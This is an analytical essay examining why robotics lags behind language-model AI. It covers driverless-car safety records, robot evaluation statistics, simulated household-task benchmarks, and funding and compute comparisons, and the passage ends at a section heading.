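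By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These results cover only some kinds of driving. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in Waymo's data stayed on urban roads it had already mapped.

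Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 crashes with injuries. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies that they had about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, while human drivers would have had one every 260,000 miles. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, even a human driver would go a year and a half between such crashes, driving day and night. A robot that takes ten seconds for each step and is 99% reliable makes a mistake about every 17 minutes. Most of those mistakes would hurt nobody, but the comparison indicates how reliable a car must be before it can replace a human driver.

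Missing data on rare situations may be one reason for the delay. Patnam says the first 90% of the capability came relatively quickly, while the last 10% became harder and more expensive with each step. An event that happens once in ten million miles would have occurred only about 27 times in all of Waymo's driverless driving.

Waymo's cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a construction zone. The next day, one tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), and Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in all its markets.

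More driving doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Tesla's supervised system, which requires a person to watch the road, has covered more than 16 billion kilometres. Its robotaxis had driven only about 5 million kilometres by October 2026, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026). Waymo's cars had already driven nearly 90 times that distance without a driver. The companies' vehicles and methods differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of data. Most supervised driving is routine, and when something unusual happens, the person may take over before the system shows what it would have done.

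Regulation accounts for some of the restrictions on driverless cars. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) explains that Tesla uses human test drivers where the company lacks driverless permits. But Tesla's driverless service in Austin also keeps to slow streets and parking lots within a limited area, so permits aren't the only constraint. California's freeway ban was itself a response to mistakes by Waymo's cars.

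Other obstacles can slow the spread of a system that already drives well. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Lyft's finance chief expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to spread widely because of hardware, operations and public hostility to AI, as well as regulation.

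The safety standard and the shortage of examples of rare situations together probably explain more of the delay than regulation does. The standard determines how rare a situation has to be before a developer can ignore it. A developer could ignore something that happens once in a million miles if one serious mistake every thousand miles were acceptable, but not if the limit were one every million. A stricter standard therefore increases the amount of data a car needs, unless the car can work out how to behave in situations it has never met.

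### Whether household robots will spread faster

Levine expects household robots to develop faster than driverless cars did. In 2025, his median estimate was about five years until a robot could run a house by itself. He thinks developers starting in 2025 are better placed than Google was in 2009, when a carefully engineered perception system could produce a good demonstration but failed to generalise. He does not claim that robotics is easier than driving.

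He also thinks a robot could start with a smaller job, such as making coffee, and take on the rest of the coffee shop's work as it improved. Many of its mistakes would be harmless, so it could correct them and learn from them. Finally, language models can provide some common sense. A robot that sees a slippery-floor sign could work out what might happen without falling first.

Patel objects that an impressive demonstration in five years might be followed by another ten years of work before robots were ready for wide use. He also points out that Google, Meta and others have had modern neural networks and large amounts of video and language data for years, and have still run into obstacles. Patnam thinks robotics is arguably harder than driving because a car has only a few possible actions at any moment, while a robot can move in countless ways. Levine agrees that manipulation is in some ways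 "a much, much harder problem".

Waymo and Tesla also started small, in limited areas. But a taxi in a single neighbourhood still has to watch for children and trucks, whereas a laundry can give a folding robot its own space. Levine's case is therefore stronger for robots that do one harmless job than for a housekeeping robot that has to deal with knives, a stove and a toddler. Both men have an interest in the matter, since Levine's company develops robot policies and Patnam is an investor who argues for training robots on internet video instead.

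### What safety standards restrict

Current safety standards leave a gap for humanoids in factories. BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, does not address the risks of robots that move around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. Balance is a serious safety problem because a humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody.

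The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. The work began in July 2025 and is planned to take three years, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an article by Novanta, a component maker that is helping to write the standard. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't set safety requirements for humanoids in homes.

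The missing standard probably delays the use of humanoids more than it limits their training data. Companies can already collect data in their own buildings, and the draft standard excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. The lack of a standard also doesn't affect fixed arms, which produced many of the results on keys, clothes and napkins.

### Robots where nobody can get hurt

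Robots in laboratories and closed-off work areas are the best test of how much safety limits explain robotics' slow progress. If danger were the main obstacle, robots should do well wherever they can't hurt anyone.

In Rivière and Denain's ratings, robots could not do seven of the eleven industrial and household tasks with reasonable reliability even in the laboratory, so the standard for deployment is not the only reason they aren't widely used for those tasks. That standard could explain the delay for three other tasks, such as folding laundry, which robots did fairly well in the laboratory but not yet in wide use.

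Several of the laboratory failures have nothing to do with danger. Google DeepMind's robot succeeded at an easy version of lacing shoes 70% of the time after 2,000 demonstrations, and at a messier version 40% of the time after 3,000. ByteDance's robot got laces through the eyelets 83% of the time. Failing to lace a shoe injures nobody, and a robot can practise as often as its developers like. The danger of testing robots in homes could still deprive them of broader experience, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the trouble with laces.

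Robots have been much more reliable where people also removed most of the variety. Amazon's Vulcan picks items in an area that is closed to people and designed for the robot. Similarly, Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks in remote mines, which have few passers-by and fewer surprises than city streets. The trucks' success doesn't show whether the lower danger or the lower variety matters more, because mines reduce both. Tying shoelaces helps to separate the two, because it remains difficult for robots even when there is no danger.

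High reliability can also matter more for cost than for safety. Figure demonstrated a humanoid that sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of human speed. Its mistakes were harmless, but a warehouse would need someone to correct them. Robots that get stuck a few hours into a shift create a similar problem, because calling a person to fix them raises costs and reduces output (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

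Dyna has since taken its folding robots into commercial laundry work. According to Rivière and Denain, the robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. That would leave up to about 2,000 rejected towels, which are easy to fold again. Generalist AI also claims 99% reliability for GEN-1 on a broader range of tasks.

Towels and napkins are simple and uniform, though. Physical Intelligence reported that its robots successfully folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time, but items that are harder to fold, such as jeans, only 75% of the time. Jeans are no more dangerous than T-shirts, so safety can't explain the difference.

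## The difficulty of evaluating robots

Most published success rates for robots come from companies that tested their own machines, often with only a few dozen attempts. Such tests can make robotics' lag look larger or smaller than it is. Slow tests can also add to the lag, because researchers improve a policy by changing something and checking whether it helped. If each check takes a week, they can try only about 50 ideas a year.

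### What a real-robot test involves

A rollout is one attempt by a policy at a task, from start to success or failure. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute describes an unusually careful way of running rollouts. Before each one, an evaluator views the live camera image with a picture of the intended scene laid over it, and moves the objects until the two match.

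The evaluator then runs every policy once from that starting scene, in random order and without knowing which policy is which, before setting up the next scene. The random order matters because conditions change during the day. The light shifts, somebody knocks a camera, or the pads on a gripper wear down. If one policy ran all morning and another all afternoon, these changes could look like a difference in skill.

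Scoring takes human judgement too. Toyota's evaluators recorded whether the robot finished the task, and they answered yes-or-no questions about steps along the way, such as whether it had grasped the apple. The share of steps completed gave a partial score. When other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, they found errors in 2.3% of the success judgements and 6.25% of all the answers.

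Testers also have to decide what to do when a robot gets stuck. If a person frees the gripper and the robot then finishes the job, one laboratory might count a success and another a failure. Time limits also affect success rates. Toyota's robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, apparently because evaluators let real attempts run longer than the simulator allowed. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to recordings of the real attempts, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

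Toyota made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50% so that differences between policies would show. Easier starting positions would have raised the rates without any change in the robot. A success rate is therefore weak evidence of how far robots lag unless one knows how hard the test was.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose one policy truly succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%. Researchers usually want a test with 5% significance, meaning that it would wrongly find a difference between equally good policies only 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates, the approximate number of rollouts is

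rollouts per policy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For success rates of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 196 rollouts per policy. If each rollout takes three minutes, including the reset, comparing the two policies takes about 20 robot-hours.

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy | Robot-hours for both policies |
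|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 79 | 8 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 20 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 | 43 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,320 | 232 |

The last row shows a problem for anyone trying to build a reliable robot. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, but a laboratory with one robot would need almost six 40-hour weeks to confirm the improvement.

Many published tests are far smaller. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested several versions of a policy on 12 real tabletop tasks, with 20 trials per task. The best version succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a gap too large to be chance. But the best version beat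 the next best by only 139 successes to 130, in 240 trials each. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would have taken about 2,700 trials of each version.

Researchers can reduce the number of rollouts they need by starting both policies from the same scenes, which removes some of the luck, and by using a sequential test, which lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Comparing more policies requires more rollouts, because every extra pair adds another chance of a false result. Four policies make six pairs, and keeping the overall risk of a false result at 5% would then take about 300 rollouts per policy.

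Developers of models that write code or solve maths problems rarely face this difficulty. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or compare a numerical answer with the correct one, and it can check thousands of attempts at once. Every attempt starts from identical conditions, and the developer can use the same scores to train the model.

Well-funded companies can save much of this time by testing on many robots at once. A company with 20 robots and 20 evaluators could finish the comparison between 80% and 90% in about an hour. Slow evaluation therefore restricts university laboratories more than the best-funded companies, although those companies would still need nearly a day and a half to confirm an improvement from 98% to 99%.

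### What Toyota found

Researchers at Toyota tested whether training one policy on many tasks helps it learn a particular task. They pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of their own, then trained them further on individual tasks and compared them with policies trained only on the task in question. They ran 1,800 rollouts on real robots, normally 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation they normally ran 200 for each combination, so the comparisons on 16 familiar simulated tasks alone took about 19,000 rollouts.

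After further training, the pretrained policies did better on average than the single-task policies, both on tasks from their pretraining data and on new ones. On new simulated tasks, they matched the single-task policies with less than 30% of the demonstrations. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations outscored a single-task policy given all of them. Performance rose as the researchers added pretraining data, as it did in Generalist's and AgiBot's experiments.

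The advantage was much harder to see in individual tasks. Under ordinary conditions, the pretrained policy was clearly better on only 3 of the 16 familiar simulated tasks, even with 200 rollouts each, and was worse on one. When the researchers altered the scenes, it was clearly better on 10. On five difficult real tasks, it was clearly better on two when measured by success rate and on four when measured by partial scores. A laboratory that ran 20 rollouts of one task and recorded only complete successes would probably have missed the benefit of pretraining.

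For each pair of policies, the Toyota researchers compared success rates with a sequential test and average partial scores with a t-test. They used a stricter significance threshold when comparing several policies on the same task. The tests covered only the networks they had trained, so the results don't show how much performance would vary if the same policies were trained again. After finishing the evaluations, the team discovered an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data. The error may have lowered the pretrained policy's scores when it was tested without further training on individual tasks.

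### Shared tests on real robots

Laboratories use different robots, objects and rooms, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) tried to solve this by having evaluators at seven academic institutions compare policies in pairs, without knowing which was which. They used the same kind of robot but tested it in different places on different tasks. Atreya and colleagues combined the evaluators' judgements into an overall ranking of seven policies. After more than 600 paired episodes, they concluded that this ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional central test.

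Seven policies make 21 pairs, so an even split would give each pair only about 30 episodes. The ranking can still be fairly reliable because a policy's results against one rival also help place it relative to the others. But a ranking can't measure how far robotics lags, because the best of seven policies might do most household jobs or almost none of them.

RoboDojo, a newer shared test, combines real robots with simulation. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public robot policies it was compared with on 42 RoboDojo tasks, although it had trouble with precise and fast movements.

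### Misleading videos and simulated benchmarks

A real video of a robot can still mislead viewers. If a robot succeeds 30% of the time and a company films ten attempts, it has about a 97% chance of recording at least one success. The company can also speed up the video, cut out pauses, or place the objects exactly where they were in the training data. Viewers then learn almost nothing about how often the robot could repeat the task or how it would perform elsewhere.

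Simulated benchmarks count the failures too, but a policy can do well on them without much general skill. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks on which many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success rates fell to 0%. Models kept making the same grasping movement when an irrelevant object replaced the target, and their movements didn't change when the instruction was meaningless text. They had apparently memorised sequences of movements that worked in the standard scenes.

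Newer models may be less fragile. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) made seven kinds of change to the original tasks, producing 10,030 variations. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model succeeded 96.75% of the time on ordinary LIBERO and 80.03% on these variations, without extra training. LIBERO-PRO made different changes, so the two results don't prove that models improved from 0% to 80%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also found serious weaknesses in seven public policies across 93,800 rollouts. Distracting instructions made two of them fail almost every time, and motion blur especially harmed another.

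Anyone who relied on the standard LIBERO scores would conclude that robots were close to mastering simple manipulation, and would underestimate robotics' lag.

### The BEHAVIOR challenge

In simulation, hardware is free, accidents are harmless and a computer does the scoring. If hardware costs, accidents and scoring were the main causes of robotics' lag, policies should do well on simulated household tasks. The largest test of this kind is the BEHAVIOR challenge, an annual contest run from Stanford. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) set 100 tasks in seven simulated homes and other buildings, and supplied 20,000 demonstrations, totaling 1,950 hours, recorded by people controlling the simulated robot.

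The robot has wheels, two arms with simple grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. Tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and demonstrations last almost six minutes on average. The organisers rank entries by Q-score, the average share of a task's goal conditions that the robot meets. A robot that puts away three of four toys might score 0.75, but the attempt would not count as a full success.

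| Entry | Tasks | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026, second place | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Anyverse | 100 | 0.498 | 32.1% |
| 2026, ninth place | 100 | 0.446 | 27.3% |

The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed 2026 entry, which starts from a model pretrained to predict both video and actions. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-placed entry. That team measured its own result on public test scenes, while the organisers checked the other three results on hidden scenes.

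Larchenko's team also won in 2025, so its results can be compared on the same 50 tasks. Its learned policy's score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the 2026 rules allowed less time. The team credits longer training, demonstrations of another 50 tasks, a better model and bug fixes, but can't separate their effects.

The hidden tests matter because a team's own scores can be too high. He's team measured a Q-score of 0.613 itself and got 0.615 from the organisers, but the Shanghai and Anyverse team reported 0.641 on public scenes and scored 0.498 on hidden ones. The second team blames the smaller language model it had to submit to supervise the robot's actions. That can't easily explain the whole drop, because its action policy without any supervisor also fell from 0.604 in public to 0.495 in the hidden test, though the submitted version may have been different. The team had also selected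 its public records from batches of evaluations, which could have raised the public scores.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge rules forbid repeating a test scene and submitting the best result. If a policy succeeded 40% of the time, choosing the best of three attempts at each scene would make it appear to succeed 78% of the time.

Simulated scoring also takes time. The Shanghai and Anyverse team estimates that its 1,000 test episodes would have taken 1,275 hours if run one after another. It finished in 18.1 hours by running 24 simulations at a time on eight graphics processors. Larchenko and colleagues needed about 20 hours and $300 for a similar test. The organisers had only enough computing power to check the top few entries on hidden scenes. Still, any team with a few hundred dollars could run a thousand long household rollouts in a day, which almost no laboratory could do with real robots.

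### Why simulated robots still fail

Even in these conditions, the second-placed entry failed to complete the task in almost 59% of its attempts. Expensive hardware, danger and slow scoring can't directly explain those failures, but they could have contributed indirectly, because many entries start from models such as π0.5, which learned from scarce recordings of real robots.

People completed every task by controlling the simulated robot, so its body doesn't make the tasks impossible either. The robot also trains and tests in the same simulator, so the sim-to-real gap doesn't affect its results. But a simulator can make a task harder or easier than the real version if it models friction or contact incorrectly, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge organisers were still correcting faults in 2026, such as errors in the recorded speeds of the robot's joints and in the behaviour of light switches.

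Larchenko and colleagues reviewed ten tasks from both years. Full success rose from 20% to 36%, and the robot less often did things in the wrong order or fell over. But failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking and placing, numbered around 30 in each year. Dexterity may still have improved, because more attempts now reach the difficult steps instead of failing earlier for other reasons.

Limited demonstrations could explain some of the failures. There are 200 for each task, and almost none show a robot recovering from a mistake. The policy's score at cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test scenes, the tray was on a lower refrigerator shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in the demonstrations. More varied recordings might have helped, but a person who had only taken bacon from the top shelf would have no trouble taking it from the one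 below. The policy also failed in the other three scenes, so the shelf can't be the only reason.

Larchenko's team also tried using GPT-6 Astra to control the robot on 14 tasks that its learned policy performed badly on. The model first practised each task on training scenes, where it could save the simulation, retry a difficult step and see which goals it had met. It could also study the human demonstrations. It wrote itself notes on what worked, but the team did not retrain it. In the test, the model wrote short programs that used camera and depth images to choose movements, and conventional software carried them out.

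Astra's Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The team chose these tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in its own trials, so the gap overstates its advantage. Still, the result shows that many of the learned policy's failures were not due to the simulator, the robot's body or a lack of demonstrations that any system would need. Astra had vast general knowledge from its earlier training, practised with help that the learned policy didn't have, and could reason while the simulation was paused. A typical attempt ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars, and Astra still had difficulty with pouring and precise placement.

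## Money, computing power and researchers

GPT-6 Astra outperformed a policy trained for household tasks, but its developer had far more money and computing power than any company that specialises in robots. Robots might lag partly because nobody has devoted as many resources to them as to chatbots. In that case, their slow progress would be weak evidence that either knowledge or learning algorithms are the bottleneck.

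### What investors spend on robot learning

Most investment in robotics doesn't go to robots that learn general skills. Robotics companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel raised $20.4 billion in 2025, according to *State of Robotics* (2026) by the venture capital firm F-Prime. More than half went to companies that build robots for a single industry, above all defence. Companies working on humanoids and general models for controlling robots raised $6.1 billion. This figure overstates what they spend on learning, because some of the money pays for motors and factories, but it also leaves out China.

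Robotics companies worldwide raised $27.7 billion in 2025, or 5.5% of all venture capital, according to the data firm PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026). AI and autonomy platforms, the category closest to robot learning, received $2.5 billion, including $600 million for Physical Intelligence. The $2.5 billion probably understates investment in robot learning, because robot makers that train their own policies may appear under industrial or consumer robots instead.

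Developers of large language models raised much more. *Apptronik closes $935 Million Series A* cites a finding by the research firm CB Insights that they took 41% of a record $200 billion or more in venture funding, or at least $82 billion. For 2026, Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) reports funding for Chinese companies that build AI-powered robots, and GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* reports the size of a single OpenAI funding round.

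| What the figure counts | Period | Amount raised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robotics, worldwide | 2025 | $27.7 billion | Javaheri |
| All robotics, without China | 2025 | $20.4 billion | F-Prime |
| Humanoids and general robot models, without China | 2025 | $6.1 billion | F-Prime |
| Developers of large language models | 2025 | at least $82 billion | *Apptronik closes $935 Million Series A* |
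| AI-powered robots, China only | First half of 2026 | $13.8 billion | Yicai |
| One OpenAI round | 2026 | $122 billion | GamesBeat |

By these counts, language model developers raised about 13 times as much as robot learning companies in 2025. The ratio is rough because the two figures may cover different countries. Neither figure includes projects that large companies fund from their own revenue, such as Google's Gemini Robotics.

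The difference in spending on computers is also very large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Physical Intelligence raised about $1.07 billion in its three funding rounds between March 2024 and November 2025.

The number of researchers is harder to compare. An article quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a discussion on a robotics forum, claims that fewer people work on robotics than on AI, but gives no numbers. A comparison would also depend on who counts as a robotics researcher. Somebody who improves a vision-language model may never work with a robot, yet many robot policies start from such a model.

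### Where the 1% figure comes from

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Epoch AI found that the largest robotic manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models, the most heavily trained AI models in other domains. The gap is wider between two prominent models from mid-2025. Nvidia's robot model GR00T N1.5 used about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 0.12% of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that xAI's language model Grok 4 used.

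The figures differ because the 1% compares two trends. Epoch collected 26 manipulation models that researchers had tested on real robots, then kept the 14 that were among the five largest when released. It fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time and did the same for frontier models. On 6 August 2025, the compute on the robotics trend line was about 1% of that on the frontier line. GR00T N1.5 used roughly 30% of the compute expected from its trend, and Grok 4 used about 2.5 times the compute expected from its own.

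Two Google systems from 2022, PaLM-SayCan and Inner Monologue, also raise the line for robots. Each used the large language model PaLM to plan a robot's actions, and Epoch includes all the compute that went into PaLM in each system's total. Fitting the same kind of line to the other 12 models gives a ratio of about 0.45%.

| Comparison | Robots | Frontier models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trend lines, August 2025 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 1% |
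| The same, without the two PaLM systems | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.45% |
| GR00T N1.5 and Grok 4 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.12% |
| GR00T N1.5, robot training only, and Grok 4 | 1 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.02% |

The last row leaves out the compute that went into any existing model a robot policy starts from. Epoch normally includes all of that compute because it affects what the robot does. The compute that developers use for robot training itself is usually much smaller. Among the ten models for which Epoch could separate it, the largest amount was about 10²³ operations, for GR00T N1.5, or about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

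All these ratios are uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the robot trend in August 2025 runs from 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, a factor of about 20. Epoch also left out Gemini Robotics and many other models because it could not estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30. If Google built Gemini Robotics on one of its largest language models, its compute under Epoch's counting rule could be far higher than that of the other robot models.

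The data end in mid-2025, before GEN-0 and π0.7. Epoch's list of its scaling work from April to November 2026 contains no newer estimate for manipulation. Compute more than quadrupled on both trend lines over the last year of the data. If those trends continued, the ratio would still be near 1%.

### Why robot models are small

Epoch concludes that compute isn't holding back robotic manipulation. Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that train much larger models for other purposes, so these laboratories already have the chips. Epoch infers that they can't make good use of more compute for robots under current conditions, perhaps because data are scarce and hardware is limited. Its view that data are a key constraint is based on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, not on an experiment.

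A critic can answer that robot models are small because companies invest little in them. Google's robot model RT-2, released in July 2023, used about 1% as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released that December. Google could have trained a bigger robot model, but that would have left fewer chips for Gemini. Perhaps it expected Gemini to earn more.

Specialist robotics companies are a better test, because they have no chatbot competing for the same chips. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took about 6.1 × 10²² operations to train, including pretraining done by others. If a rented chip costs roughly $2 an hour and performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that training would cost around $85,000, and a run a hundred times larger would cost about $8.5 million. The company had raised $470 million by the time it released π0.5, so lack of money can't explain why it didn't train a much larger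 model, though it couldn't have afforded a run the size of Grok 4's, at about $700 million.

Yet Physical Intelligence spends most of its money on compute. In *Physical Intelligence, Stripe veteran Lachy Groom's latest bet*, Groom says there is "always more compute you can throw at the problem". A company can need a lot of compute even if its models are small, because the final training run uses only part of it. Epoch AI compared three AI companies and found that final runs used less than half of each company's research compute. Robot developers may also use a lot of compute to generate training data, and Epoch's robot figures exclude that compute. Nvidia's Cosmos models, for example, provided data for GR00T N1, and the largest of them used about 20 times as much compute as GR00T N1.

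Scarce data can also limit the size of a training run directly. For a typical network,

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one pass through GEN-0's 270,000 hours of recordings would take about 4 × 10²² operations, assuming ten images a second and 100 tokens per image. That is less than 0.01% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Developers could use more compute by repeating the data or enlarging the model, but repetition eventually stops helping, and a larger model may be too slow to control a robot.

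So small datasets and the need for fast models probably explain much of the compute gap. For the final training run, this favours Epoch's interpretation over the critic's. But the critic could still be right about the datasets, since companies with more money can record more data.

### More compute with the same robot data

Compute seems to be at least part of the obstacle. In experiments by Generalist and by Lin and colleagues, larger networks made better use of the same recordings, and larger networks need more compute. A network with 7 billion parameters needs about seven times as much compute per example as one with 1 billion. In Lin and colleagues' test, though, the larger network also came with more pretraining on ordinary images, so its size may not fully explain the result.

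AgiBot's method of generating several predictions for each recording also helped. It takes more compute per example, but it also changed how the model learned, so the improvement may not be due to compute alone. None of these experiments shows what a hundredfold increase in compute would do.

The effect of more compute also depends on what it is used for. PaLM-SayCan used about 40 times as much compute as π0.5, but almost all of it went into PaLM. PaLM helped choose the robot's next step but didn't control its fingers, so the extra compute couldn't make the robot's grip more precise. GPT-6 Astra's mixed results in the BEHAVIOR simulator suggest that a large, general model can make up for some missing robot training, but mainly in planning and in finding another way to do a task.

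Developers can use computing power to train robots in simulation. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* reports that Figure taught its humanoid to walk this way, and that the company said a few hours of computing gave the robot years of simulated experience. Computing power can therefore replace recordings for walking, but much less so for handling objects, where simulators are less accurate.

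Google DeepMind has far more compute than most robotics companies, yet its director of robotics, Kanishka Rao, describes data as the core problem. Sugi's *The limiting factor in physical AI isn't compute or architecture* quotes him as saying that data on physical interaction are limited compared with the internet. His opinion carries some weight because his laboratory could more easily use extra compute if that were enough. But the experiments with larger networks suggest that compute also limited some models, even if data limited them more.

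### Whether slow progress keeps investors away

Lack of money can slow robotics, and slow progress can discourage investors. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes an article in which an interviewee says investors expect low returns from robotics because of its history. If so, robotics could have fallen behind for another reason and stayed behind because it lacked money.

This seems to have become less true. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains a failed prediction that investment in humanoids would decline as companies struggled to find a product customers wanted. Investment instead roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. Investors were paying for the possibility that general AI models would make robots useful later. For example, Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) reports that Figure had shipped about 150 robots when investors valued it at $39 billion, more than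 the market value of FANUC, a manufacturer with over a million robots installed.

Progress outside robotics can make investors enthusiastic about robotics. Yicai attributes the robotics boom in China to breakthroughs in language models, as well as government support and expected stock market listings. Language models also make robots better at recognising objects and following instructions, so funding and robot performance could rise together even if the money had little effect on performance.

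Robots that do paid work could also bring in both money and data. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* predicts that capable humanoids will eventually generate useful training data, but only once large numbers are in use. It estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most of the field probably hasn't reached this stage.

Underinvestment and data scarcity can both explain robotics' slow progress. If robotics is slow because companies couldn't afford enough recordings, then lack of money caused the shortage of data. Underinvestment is a separate explanation only where money would have helped in other ways, for example by paying for better robot hands or more researchers.

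### What the funding rise since 2024 can show

The recent boom in funding for robot learning offers a rough test of how much money matters. According to F-Prime, investment in humanoids and general robot models rose about twentyfold, from $0.3 billion in 2023 to $2.0 billion in 2024 and $6.1 billion in 2025. This growth doesn't show in the total for all robotics, which barely changed between 2024 and 2025 because funding for driverless cars fell from $8.4 billion to $0.9 billion.

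If lack of money had been the main obstacle, robots should have improved much faster once companies received more funding after 2023. They did improve, as π0.7's transfer of shirt folding to another robot shows. But the largest robot datasets also grew enormously over the same period, and developers had better vision-language models to start from, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from money.

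Robotics companies often invest in hardware, data and computing power at the same time. Genesis AI, a French robotics startup, raised $500 million in November 2026. It plans to build more robots, collect more data, expand its AI training and improve its robots' hands, according to CNA's *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*. If its robots improve, outsiders won't be able to tell which of these investments was responsible. The robotics boom has also made data easier to buy. PrismaX's *A year of robotics in 10 minutes* describes a surge of small companies selling robot training data, though PrismaX, which sells such data itself, considers much of it poor.

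The money also went to very few companies. Rounds of $100 million or more supplied about $5.8 billion of the $6.1 billion in F-Prime's 2025 count. In robotics as a whole, smaller rounds have been roughly flat for five years. A few companies could therefore afford far more robots and experiments, but the boom may have done little for university laboratories and small startups that wanted to try different methods.

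Much of the money also arrived too recently for its effect to be judged. Physical Intelligence closed its $600 million round in November 2025, only three months before Rivière and Denain published their ratings. In that time, the company could not have used the money to hire operators, collect large new datasets and train new policies that would affect the ratings. The poor ratings for cooking and furniture assembly are therefore weak evidence that money doesn't help. Driverless cars are a better test because investors funded them heavily for years, and their progress was still slow.

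Researchers could separate the effect of money from that of data by giving several teams the same robots and recordings but different budgets for computing, staff and experiments. The BEHAVIOR challenge does part of this by giving every team the same demonstrations. But its teams start from different pretrained models, and the contest doesn't control how much they spend.

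## Missing knowledge or a weak learner

Even if scarce data caused nearly all of robotics' lag, and not money, hardware or the other confounders, the argument from slow robots would still depend on its last premise, that a lag caused by missing data shows that knowledge limits general capability. A robot that has seen too few kitchens may fail because it lacks knowledge that any learner would need, or because its learning algorithm needs a thousand kitchens where a person needs three. Both hypotheses predict a lag wherever data are scarce.

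Experiments that add data can't separate them either. When Lin and colleagues trained policies on n environments, the shortfall from a perfect score was about β × n^α, with a negative α. If a better learner got k times as much out of each environment, its curve would be

1 − score = β × (k × n)^α

Multiplying k by ten then helps exactly as much as multiplying n by ten. With α at −0.6, within the range from those experiments, either change removes about three-quarters of the shortfall. Choosing between the hypotheses requires knowing how much a better learner could do with existing data. People are the obvious example of a better learner.

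### Patel's argument from human operators

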